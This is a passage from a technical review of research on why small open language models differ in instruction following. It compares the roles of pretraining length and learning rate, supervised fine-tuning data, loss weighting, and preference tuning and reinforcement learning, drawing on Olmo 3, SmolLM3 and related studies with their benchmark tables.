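The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints that Ai2 had saved during a single pretraining run, using Anthropic-HH, a set of assistant conversations. For each checkpoint they tried several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. They kept the one with the best score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges which of two responses is better. The checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower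 on ARC, a school science test. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens, half as much pretraining. The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to any later change. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and after fine-tuning it has two parts:

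loss after fine-tuning = loss of the base model + damage done by fine-tuning

As pretraining continues, the base model's loss falls more and more slowly, while the damage grows. Past some number of tokens, the damage grows faster than the base model's loss falls, so the total loss starts to rise.

To test the idea, the researchers trained very small models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They first added random noise to the parameters, and the same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. A lower learning rate reduces the damage, but it may also stop the model from learning the new task properly. Even with the best learning rate for each task, some models eventually got worse with more pretraining.

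The learning rate, rather than the token count, may be responsible, though. Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, so OLMo-1B's later checkpoints had both seen more text and had a lower learning rate. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) measured how much various models' predictions changed when noise was added to their parameters. Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B help separate the two explanations because their developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Sensitivity to the noise stayed flat until the rate fell, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The learning rate also doesn't fully explain the results from Springer and colleagues' tiny models,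 which all finished at a learning rate of zero and still became more sensitive with longer training.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, some with a falling learning rate and some with a constant one, and fine-tuned all of them on the same data. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model with a constant rate scored 0.8 points below the best of the others. Afterwards it scored 1.1 points above them. The 1-billion-parameter model with a constant rate went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 points ahead.

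The experiments with midtraining support the pretraining view fairly well. They compared eight combinations of learning-rate schedules for pretraining and midtraining at 8 billion parameters. After the same SFT, the best and worst models were 5.2 points apart, although only their base training differed. The ranking of the base models mostly carried over. The weakest base model was still the weakest after SFT, but the best came fourth. These scores average AlpacaEval with two tests of knowledge and truthfulness, so they only partly measure instruction following.

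Developers may be able to build base models that withstand fine-tuning better. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a training method that steers the parameters away from settings where small changes would hurt performance. Used in midtraining, the method reduced the loss of abilities during later fine-tuning on mathematics by 31% compared with the standard OLMo 2 recipe. It also reduced the loss from compressing the parameters to four bits each by 40%, which matters to people who compress small models to run on their own hardware.

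Overtraining is unlikely to explain the large gaps between small open models. A drop of 2 or 3% is small compared with the 12 to 16 points that separate the two groups of models on IFEval, and nobody in this debate has shown that overtraining makes a model worse at keeping to a word limit. Qwen3 also fits poorly with an explanation based on token count. Ettinger and colleagues' figures imply that Alibaba trained Qwen3 32B on some 35 trillion tokens. If Qwen3 8B was trained on the same text, it had about 4,000 tokens per parameter, well above the 2,500 at which OLMo-1B's performance began to drop. It still beat Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by a wide margin on reliable@10.

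### What developers disclose

That calculation is conditional because, as Ai2 observes, outsiders often have only a model's final weights. Disclosure varies even among models that people routinely compare. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma 3, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. All six are available in both base and post-trained form, but only the OLMo and Apertus models have known training data.

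Nobody outside Alibaba can check how many instructions were in Qwen3's pretraining data, whether they resembled IFEval's, or how much of the text larger models generated. The comparison between Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B is therefore weak evidence for the pretraining view, even though the two models are nearly the same size and come from the same developer.

Hidden data also weaken the argument from Hewitt and colleagues' experiments. A base model that follows instructions after training on responses alone may have learned to do so from ordinary web pages, but it may also have been trained on millions of instructions during midtraining, which amounts to instruction tuning.

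Hidden data may also contain leaked test questions. When Ettinger and colleagues searched their own midtraining sources, they found complete validation or test sets from several benchmarks, many of them in public datasets such as Flan, a large collection of instructions. Removing the leaks substantially lowered the scores on some reading and mathematics tests, but the model did better on GSM8K, which had leaked completely. Even a confirmed leak therefore doesn't show that a score is inflated. Testing for that requires retraining the model without the leaked data, which is impossible when the data are secret.

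Fully open models make such checks possible, and Ai2 released more of them in 2026. In March Ai2 (2026) published Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 6 trillion tokens, along with its training code and the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints. Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, the page accompanying the download, lists the pretraining and post-training datasets. After midtraining, Olmo Hybrid outperformed Olmo 3 in all the main areas Ai2 tested. Both the architecture and the data mixture had changed, so the comparison can't show which caused the improvement.

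Olmicro is better suited to controlled experiments. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, presents five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all trained in the same three stages. Ai2 released the data, the code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The largest model averages 56.5 on Ai2's tests of base models, about the same as SmolLM3 3B's 56.7, although it was trained on 5.27 trillion tokens and SmolLM3 on 11.2 trillion. The number of training tokens is therefore a poor guide even to the quality of a base model when recipes differ.

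With these checkpoints, a researcher could repeat Springer and colleagues' experiment at five sizes, fine-tuning each checkpoint on the same data and scoring it on IFEval and IFBench instead of AlpacaEval. They could also test the effect of instructions in midtraining by adding them for one copy of a model and leaving them out for another. Training the smallest model from scratch takes about a day on one machine with eight processors, so a university group could vary the pretraining too. The results might not carry over fully to Qwen or Llama models, because four fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent, which means they pass along a running summary of the text instead of drawing directly on every earlier token.

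## The view that instruction-tuning data decide

Two developers who start from the same base model can end up with very different assistants because each chooses its own examples for supervised fine-tuning. On the instruction-data view, this choice explains most of the gaps in instruction following between small open models. A model will keep to word limits if it was trained on thousands of examples that do so, and often won't otherwise.

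Developers disagree widely about how many examples instruction tuning takes. A well-known 2023 experiment used 1,000. For the instruct version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 2,152,112 prompts, of which 136,833, or about one in sixteen, dealt with precise instructions.

### A thousand examples or two million

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with responses. They took 750 from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. Human annotators tended to prefer the fine-tuned model's replies to those of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from Alpaca, an older instruction dataset. The annotators rated its replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

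The team explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, a form of the pretraining view in which fine-tuning only teaches a model which format to use with people. But their ablations on a 7-billion-parameter model showed that the choice of examples matters. With 2,000 examples each, varied questions from Stack Exchange produced better replies than wikiHow's uniform "how to" questions, and filtering out poor answers raised scores by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to sixteen times as many examples of the same kind did not improve the replies. In another test, as few as six examples determined whether the model could write text with a complex structure.

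Those scores are ChatGPT's ratings of how helpful each reply was. Such a grader may miss a broken constraint, or even a wrong answer. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics model 46.5%. But GPT-4o, judging the same replies, preferred the LIMA model's in 84.4% of cases.

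They also fine-tuned three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on growing numbers of instruction examples and scored them on IFEval. The scores roughly followed a power law, where D is the number of examples and a and b are constants fitted to the results:

score = a · D^(1/b)

A smaller b means additional examples help more. For Llama-3-8B, b was 11.9 with examples from Conifer, a dataset of prompts with many constraints, and 21.1 with examples from Dolly, a general dataset. One Conifer prompt is a request for advice on cold-calling investors with eight requirements, including a bulleted list. A typical Dolly prompt is "How do I start running?"

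On the fitted curves, doubling the number of examples raises the IFEval score by about 6% with Conifer and 3% with Dolly. The score is about 46 with either 100 Conifer examples or 5,000 Dolly examples, and about 64 with 5,000 Conifer examples. The curves are approximate, since instruction following scaled less predictably than mathematics or coding. Still, a poor fit is unlikely to explain a fifty-fold difference in the number of examples needed to reach the same score.

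A larger experiment found little benefit from more training data. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned twelve base models of roughly 7 billion parameters on ten datasets, producing 1,070 models. For three of the base models, they compared training on 1,000 examples with training on 20,000 from the same dataset, and the larger number did not consistently improve accuracy.

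With every dataset cut to 1,000 examples, LIMA helped less than Alpaca or UltraChat, which had less hand curation. The best predictor of a dataset's benefit was how easily the base model could already predict its text, so the best examples may differ between models.

Harada and colleagues measured instruction following with AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which a language model grades, rather than IFEval, so their result doesn't contradict the power law. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes a similar pattern for reasoning, where fewer than 1,000 curated examples are often enough and adding more sometimes makes a model worse.

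These findings fit together if a model quickly learns to respond like an assistant but learns to meet constraints more slowly, and mainly from examples that contain them. Olmo 3's two million prompts would then be less excessive than they seem. Most of them serve other purposes, including 227,579 for tool use and 186,345 for one set of Python problems. But even its 136,833 prompts for precise instructions are about 27 times as many as the Conifer examples in the power-law experiment.

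### Adding one kind of data at a time

Ettinger and colleagues used an ablation on the older OLMo 2 to help choose the data mixture for Olmo 3 Instruct. They fine-tuned separate models, each on a base mix of 100,000 examples from an updated version of OLMo 2's SFT data plus up to 100,000 examples of one other kind. The table gives three of the eight test scores and the average of all eight. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and GSM8K is the school mathematics test.

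| Training data | IFEval | HumanEval | GSM8K | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 61.7 | 23.2 | 30.1 | 29.0 |
| + precise instructions | 74.1 | 14.6 | 42.2 | 30.7 |
| + Aya (multilingual) | 60.3 | 21.3 | 31.4 | 29.1 |
| + FLAN (academic tasks) | 60.3 | 21.3 | 34.7 | 30.3 |
| + WildChat (real conversations) | 59.7 | 23.2 | 32.2 | 30.9 |
| + code | 57.3 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 28.7 |
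| + science | 57.3 | 20.7 | 34.9 | 29.4 |
| + safety | 56.0 | 14.0 | 28.2 | 27.0 |
| + mathematics | 54.0 | 18.3 | 39.7 | 29.3 |

This is the best evidence for the instruction-data view. The IFEval scores range from 54.0 to 74.1, although every model started from OLMo 2 and shared the same 100,000 examples. That 20-point range is wider than the gap of 12 to 16 points between the better and worse groups of small open models on the same benchmark. A developer could drop from the better group to the worse one by adding mathematics data where a competitor added data with constraints.

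A weakness of the design is that each addition changes the amount of data as well as the mix. But if only the amount mattered, the other seven additions should also have raised IFEval scores, and all of them lowered the scores. Some of those drops are small enough to be chance. The larger ones are most likely due to dilution, because when mathematics makes up half of the examples, a smaller share of training goes to whatever instruction-following data the base mix contained.

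However, in the run that gained most on IFEval, the coding score fell from 23.2 to 14.6, which is 14 fewer problems solved out of 164. Chance could account for part of that drop, but a developer who sells a coding assistant would want to know about it before adding the data. Safety data lowered the coding score slightly further, to 14.0, without improving the IFEval score.

More surprisingly, precise instructions raised the GSM8K mathematics score by 12 points, more than the mathematics data did. One possible reason is that a model that keeps to a requested format puts its answers where the scoring software looks for them. The average of the seven tests other than IFEval rose only from 24.3 to 24.5, so the gains and losses on those tests roughly cancelled out.

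A parallel ablation for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 shows how much a dataset's effect depends on what is already in the mix. A model fine-tuned on the base mix of 100,000 worked reasoning examples scored only 35.7 on IFEval. Adding Persona IF, a set of precise instructions, raised the score to 70.4. Ordinary conversations raised it to 48.8, although they had slightly lowered it in the other ablation, and safety data raised it to 40.9. A mix made only of reasoning problems apparently contains so little about other requests that almost any added variety improves the score. The coding score fell again, from 35.4 to 25.0 with Persona IF.

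The order of training also matters. In an intermediate version of Olmo 3 Instruct, fine-tuning on reasoning examples before instruct examples raised the IFEval score from 81.0 to 84.7. The team kept this order for the final model.

After SFT alone, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct scored 81.7 on IFEval, higher than the finished versions of Granite 3.3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Apertus 8B. But on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, it scored 27.4, about the same as the finished Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The team had removed training prompts that closely matched the test prompts, but such a filter leaves in new prompts with the same types of constraint. Part of the 12-point gain in the mixing ablation may therefore come from training on constraints like IFEval's.

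### How much weight to give the prompt

Developers also decide which parts of each example the model should learn to predict. An SFT example consists of prompt tokens, such as "Answer in at most 50 words. How do I return a pair of shoes?", and response tokens, which make up the reply. Usually the loss is computed only on the response, so the model reads the prompt but isn't trained to predict it.

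Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave each part an adjustable weight:

loss = −(1/N) · (λₚ · Σ log P(prompt token) + λᵣ · Σ log P(response token))

Each probability P depends on all the preceding tokens, and N is the number of tokens with nonzero weight. The usual setting is λₚ = 0 and λᵣ = 1. With both weights at 1, the model trains on the whole example, as in pretraining.

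The team tried six values for each of the two weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and left out the case where both are zero, which gave 35 settings. They applied every setting to five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and to three datasets: LIMA, a cleaned version of Alpaca, and 150,000 examples from Tülu-v2.

The test of prompt sensitivity used 5,000 Alpaca prompts and variants that introduced spelling mistakes, new wording or a different format without changing the request. The POSIX index measures how much the probability of a response shifts when one variant replaces another. The usual setting produced the least sensitive model in only 1 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

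A setting picked at random from the 35 would come first in about one combination in 35, so the usual setting's single win in 15 doesn't show that it is especially bad. Two other results are more informative. Lower response weights consistently reduced sensitivity, and models tuned in the usual way were often more sensitive than their base models. For Llama-3-8B, this happened with all three datasets.

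Training a model to follow instructions could make it more sensitive to changes in those instructions. Chatterjee and colleagues found that, in two of the three models they examined, tuning with the usual loss setting made the training prompts less probable but barely changed the probability of the responses. They suspect that the model gets worse at representing prompts because nothing in the loss preserves that ability, while full weight on the responses encourages it to memorise common patterns of reply. Such a model could depend on superficial cues in a prompt, and a spelling mistake or a new format would then disrupt it. This remains a hypothesis, since the shift in probabilities doesn't show what caused the sensitivity.

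On IFEval, too, lower response weights tended to do better, and the best weight was below 0.4 in 9 of the 15 combinations. Higher weights did better on tests of conversation. Some models even improved on IFEval when the loss covered only the prompts, which meant they were never trained to produce responses. Hewitt and colleagues got instruction following from responses without prompts, so either half of an example seems able to bring out an ability the base model already had. That supports the pretraining view at least as much as the view that instruction data decide.

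The best weights beat the usual setting by an average of 6.55% across all five benchmarks. This overstates what a developer could expect, because the team picked the best of 35 settings after seeing the scores, and no single setting was best for every model and dataset. A few gains are too large to dismiss, such as Mistral-7B's rise from 53.2 to 64.0 on the Alpaca data. But since most developers use the same setting, loss weighting probably explains little of the difference between their released models.

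### The SmolLM3 recipe

Like Olmo 3, the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 has an open recipe. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), its SFT data contain 1.8 billion tokens, about 2,400 times as many as LIMA's. One billion come from 12 datasets of direct answers and 0.8 billion from 10 datasets with written-out reasoning. Training made four passes over all of it.

The SmolLM3 team had trouble finding reasoning examples for everyday conversation, multi-turn exchanges and languages other than English. They filled the gaps by giving existing prompts to the larger Qwen3-32B and keeping its reasoning and answers. SmolLM3's skill in those areas is therefore partly distilled, as Olmo 3's is.

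Like Ettinger and colleagues, Hugging Face chose its data mixture through ablations, varying the ratio of reasoning to direct answers and the datasets within each. Both teams, working on different models, considered the mixture worth testing extensively. But Hugging Face's announcement doesn't give the scores, so readers can't tell which choices helped SmolLM3 follow instructions or which other abilities they weakened.

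The SFT data are also only part of the relevant training. Before SFT, SmolLM3 went through 140 billion tokens of midtraining on reasoning examples, nearly twenty times as many as it saw in SFT. Comparing only the SFT sets of SmolLM3 and another model would miss most of the example responses that SmolLM3 learned from.

The SmolLM3 team kept the usual loss weighting, which leaves users' messages out of the loss. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), one reader's summary of the later guide *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), reports that this brought small but consistent gains, particularly on IFEval. Chatterjee and colleagues got their best IFEval results with an average prompt weight of 0.48, but the two findings may be compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Leaving prompts out may well beat giving every token full weight, which was also rarely the best choice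 in Chatterjee and colleagues' experiment, and still do worse than an intermediate weight. SmolLM3's far larger dataset and earlier midtraining could also change which weight works best.

### Accuracy and stability

A serious objection to the instruction-data view is that its best evidence concerns accuracy rather than robustness. IFEval gives each request in only one wording, so the mixing ablations show that suitable data make a model comply more often, but not whether it still complies when someone rephrases the request.

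IFEval accuracy is a partial guide to reliability, since it ranked Dong and colleagues' six small models in the same order as reliable@10 did. But the gaps between models can differ in size. Llama-3.1-8B leads Qwen2.5-7B by 2.8 points on IFEval and by 6.6 on reliable@10. A 12-point accuracy gain from a new data mix could therefore come with a large improvement in reliability or a modest one. Scoring the nine models from the Olmo 3 ablation on IFEval++ would show how much reliability changed with these mixtures.

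Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured stability directly, on the much narrower task of judging whether a passage answers a search query. Choi tested each model with ten wordings of the instruction, before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 query-passage pairs. Every training example used the same instruction, which was not among the ten, and Choi repeated the training with a short instruction and with a detailed one.

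The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well a model ranks the top ten passages. Instruction sensitivity is the standard deviation of that score across the ten wordings, so a lower value means the score varies less with wording.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, with the short instruction | After, with the detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
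| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

In the two smallest models, sensitivity fell by 54 to 71%. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B scored anywhere from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the wording. After training with the short instruction, it scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Ordinary SFT can evidently make a small model much steadier, even when the training data contain only one wording. (Some developers deliberately train on several.)

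At 8 billion parameters there was less instability to remove. Neither change in Qwen3-8B is statistically reliable by itself, but the difference between them is. The detailed instruction left the model more sensitive than the short one did, with identical queries and passages in both runs. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, which could be due to chance, and Mistral-7B showed none. Choi doesn't know which feature of the instruction was responsible, because the two instructions differed both in length and in how strictly they defined relevance.

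All five models had already been through their developers' own instruction tuning, so the experiment can't show how much stability a general SFT mix gives a base model. The improvement may also have a less flattering explanation. After thousands of examples of a single task, a model may perform it almost regardless of the instruction, and a model whose output didn't depend on the instruction at all would have a sensitivity of zero. If the online shop fine-tuned its assistant only on 50-word replies, the assistant might keep to 50 words however the developer phrased the rule, and might still do so after the developer raised the limit and asked for at least 100.

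## The view that preference tuning and reinforcement learning decide

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only good replies. If the online shop's assistant tends to write 53 words, more examples of short replies may help, but that training never marks a 53-word reply as a failure. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning compare better replies with worse ones, and in reinforcement learning the model writes the replies itself. On this view, small open models differ mainly because some developers used these methods to train their models on constraints, while others didn't or stopped early.

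The idea is plausible even before any experiment. Robustness depends on how often a model succeeds, and reinforcement learning acts directly on that frequency.

### One training step

Pyatkin and colleagues make training prompts by taking requests from a public SFT collection and attaching up to five or six constraints to each. They keep a list of constraints that contradict each other so that no prompt combines them. Suppose one prompt is the customer's question about returning shoes, with the constraints that the answer have at most 50 words and exactly three bullet points.

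The model uses random sampling to write a group of varied replies to this prompt, and a program checks each one. If the developer weights every constraint equally, the reward R is the number of checks the reply passes.

Ettinger and colleagues use a stricter rule for Olmo 3, with a reward of 1 if the reply passes every check and 0 otherwise.

A reward means little by itself, since some prompts are much easier than others. Both teams therefore use versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each reply with the others in its group. In the Olmo 3 version, the advantage of reply i in a group of G replies is

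advantageᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G).

Here is a group of four:

| Reply | Words | Bullet points | Checks passed | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 3 | 2 | +1 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 48 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 90 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 120 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |

When the reward is the number of checks passed, replies 2 and 3 get an average score, so they have no effect on the model. Under the stricter rule, training discourages them as strongly as reply 4, which broke both constraints.

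The last step changes the parameters so that tokens in replies with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in replies with a negative one become less so. For each token, training tries to increase

min(ρ · a, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) · a),

where a is the reply's advantage and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. The clip function holds ρ between two limits, which stops one lucky reply from changing the model too much. Every token in a reply has the same advantage, including those that have nothing to do with bullet points or length.

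If all four replies pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Ettinger and colleagues discard these groups and draw new prompts to replace them. The method therefore works only if the model already succeeds some of the time.

Small models can often follow an instruction that they fail on the first try. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, sampled many replies to each IFEval prompt from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The share of prompts with at least one passing reply among 64 was more than 20% higher than the share that passed on a single try. Reinforcement learning could turn these occasional successes into regular ones, but it has fewer good replies to reward when success is rare. *ImpRIF* (2026) reports only modest gains from reinforcement learning alone on instructions that require several steps of hidden reasoning,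 probably because the untrained model seldom produced good reasoning to reward. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked best.

### Olmo 3 after each stage

Ettinger and colleagues scored their models after every stage of post-training. Instruct answers directly, while Think writes out its reasoning first.

| Model | Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
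| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |

(Their main results table gives 85.6 rather than 85.8 for the finished Instruct model.)

In Think, reinforcement learning added 12 points on IFEval and 13 on IFBench. The IFEval gain is about as large as the smaller estimate of the gap between the better and worse groups of small open models. In Instruct, it added only 4 points on IFEval and 3 on IFBench, and the IFBench gain could be chance. Instruct had less room to improve on IFEval, but that can't explain the small gain on IFBench, where it still failed two thirds of the prompts.

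Some of the IFEval gain comes from training on the same types of constraints that IFEval tests. The constraints in the reinforcement-learning prompts come from IFEval's 25 types and 29 others that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote for training. IFBench's constraints are in neither set, so Think's 13-point gain there is better evidence of a general improvement.

The larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think gives a cleaner comparison. After releasing it, the team continued the same reinforcement-learning run from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Its IFEval score rose from 89.0 to 93.8 and its IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1. The base, SFT and DPO were the same, so the extra training explains the gains. The scores were still rising when the team ran out of computing time and stopped. Two models with identical recipes could differ by 20 points on IFBench because one developer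 had the computing time for a longer run.

DPO contributes much less to these scores. In another experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the team ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning with and without DPO beforehand. The model scored 82.3 on IFEval with DPO and 82.8 without it. DPO was still worth doing because it raised the average over ten tests from 71.9 to 74.1.

The choice of preference pairs can even lower compliance. Ettinger and colleagues started with a development version of Instruct that scored 83.2 on IFEval and tried tuning it on six sets of pairs, which produced scores from 78.6 to 84.5. The lowest score came from pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the better reply and Qwen3 0.6B the worse one, although the same pairs raised the score on a mathematics test from 65.5 to 79.1. A much larger model's reply is usually better in many ways, but it may not be better at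 keeping to a word limit.

Reinforcement learning can harm instruction following far more when the reward is general approval. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a family of NVIDIA models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model estimates how much people would like each reply. RLHF raised the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on ArenaHard, a test of replies to difficult user requests, by 18 points but lowered its IFEval score by 21, to 45.5. Its IFBench score hardly changed. NVIDIA also used a separate stage of reinforcement learning on constraints. A developer who stopped after RLHF would have released the model with the low IFEval score.

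*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) puts the constraint stage first because training on constraints can make replies less pleasing, which the later RLHF can repair. In that model, RLHF had a negligible effect on instruction-following scores. The two accounts also differ in other ways, so the order of the stages may not be what protected the newer model. Either way, the 21-point drop shows that "reinforcement learning" is too broad a label to explain the variation, and what the reward measures matters more than whether a developer used the method.

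Another developer reports results similar to those for Olmo 3 Think. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares a model called Evon before and after 40 steps of reinforcement learning. IFEval rose from 66.4 to 82.8 and IFBench from 21.7 to 44.3, but a Hindi version of IFEval fell from 52.7 to 50.6.

### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

The stage-by-stage scores don't show whether DPO is a poor way to teach constraints or whether developers use it for other things. Pyatkin and colleagues tested this with Tülu 3 8B, Ai2's post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. They collected replies to constrained prompts from five other models and ran the checking programs on those replies. For each of 31,751 prompts, they paired a reply that met every constraint with one that didn't. They then trained with DPO on the pairs, or with GRPO on the same prompts and checks.

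| Starting point | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

GRPO leads by nine or ten points on IFEval, which is too much to attribute to chance. The second round of DPO may not have raised the IFEval score, because the team lists the same starting model at 81.1 elsewhere.

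A likely reason is that the DPO pairs show other models' mistakes. If Tülu 3 usually misses a word limit by three words, a pair in which Yi-34B forgot a keyword doesn't help much. GRPO trains the model on its own replies, so the mistakes it corrects change as the model improves. However, GRPO also uses far more computation, with 16 new replies for every prompt, and the team reports only one configuration of DPO. Better-tuned DPO, or DPO with pairs from Tülu 3's own replies, might narrow the gap.

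On IFBench the differences are only 3.4 and 1.3 points, both within the margin of error for 300 prompts. They are weak evidence that GRPO mostly teaches the constraints it trains on, because the pairing method needed prompts that at least one of the five models could answer perfectly, and this left mostly easy ones. More than half of the fully correct replies were to prompts with a single constraint. The team's final Tülu 3 model, which also went through GRPO after DPO, reached 92.2 on IFEval and 44.6 on IFBench, so GRPO can improve performance on unfamiliar constraints by much more than this comparison shows.

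DPO may also help more with other kinds of instruction. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), DPO and additional SFT data together raised OLMo 2 7B's score on a system-prompt version of IFEval from 35.1 to 64.9, though the figures for that model don't separate their effects.

### Program checks and model judges

Peng and colleagues use a program to check hard constraints (length, format and keywords). A program can't determine whether a reply is friendly, so for soft constraints such as style they use QwQ-32B, a larger model that reasons before it answers. The reward is the average of the two results.

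One study trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on about 22,000 prompts with an average of six constraints each, then repeated the training with parts of the reward removed. Multi-IF tests instruction following over several turns of conversation, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints, including soft ones.

| Who checks the replies | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
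| (Before reinforcement learning) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Program for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for everything | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft, nothing for hard | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Program for hard, nothing for soft | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Program for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Program checks alone gave the lowest IFEval score of the five, although IFEval tests only constraints that a program can check. They also lowered the CFBench score below its starting point. Peng and colleagues conclude that checking only hard constraints is a poor way to train instruction following.

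That conclusion is too general. Pyatkin and colleagues used only program checks, started from the same SFT model, and reached 85.77 on IFEval. The prompts probably explain the difference. About 78% of the constraints in Peng and colleagues' data are soft, so without the judge a reply could ignore most of what its prompt asked for and still earn full reward. In Pyatkin and colleagues' data, every attached constraint had a check. A reward seems to work well when it covers the constraints in the training prompts, whether a program or a judge checks them.

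The quality of the judge matters too. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than twice its size but doesn't reason first, lowered the IFEval score by almost eight points. But QwQ-32B took up about 80% of the time of each training step, even on eight processors of its own. A 7-billion-parameter judge that the team fine-tuned on QwQ-32B's verdicts needed only one processor and still brought the trained model to 80.0 on IFEval. *STAIF* (2026) instead uses preference tuning for soft constraints and verifiable rewards for hard ones.

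### Whether learning to reason helps

Much of the reinforcement learning in recent small models rewards correct answers in mathematics and code rather than compliance with constraints, and it teaches the model to write long reasoning before answering. Researchers disagree about how this affects instruction following.

Olmo 3 Instruct gained 3.7 points on IFEval when its SFT started from the Think model. Its finished replies were no longer than before and contained no leftover reasoning. Learning to reason may have helped the model comply even when it answers directly. The gain may instead have come from the Think model's SFT data, which included about 359,000 examples of precise instructions, more than twice as many as Instruct's own. A Think model trained without those examples would have made a better test.

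Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, reached the opposite conclusion. They built MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with constraints such as "no commas" or "answer in Chinese", and tested 23 reasoning models. The best, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints in only 50.7% of cases. The team then trained several base models on mathematics alone and measured both abilities. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

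| Training | All constraints met | Accuracy on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| SFT on reasoning | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| SFT, then RL | 7.62 | 32.82 |
| RL only | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| RL only, with a small reward for the reasoning format | 14.52 | 24.80 |

In one base model, accuracy more than doubled after SFT and RL, while compliance halved. The general claim rests largely on this model, because the other three started at 10% compliance or below and fell by about two points at most, which could be chance on 420 problems.

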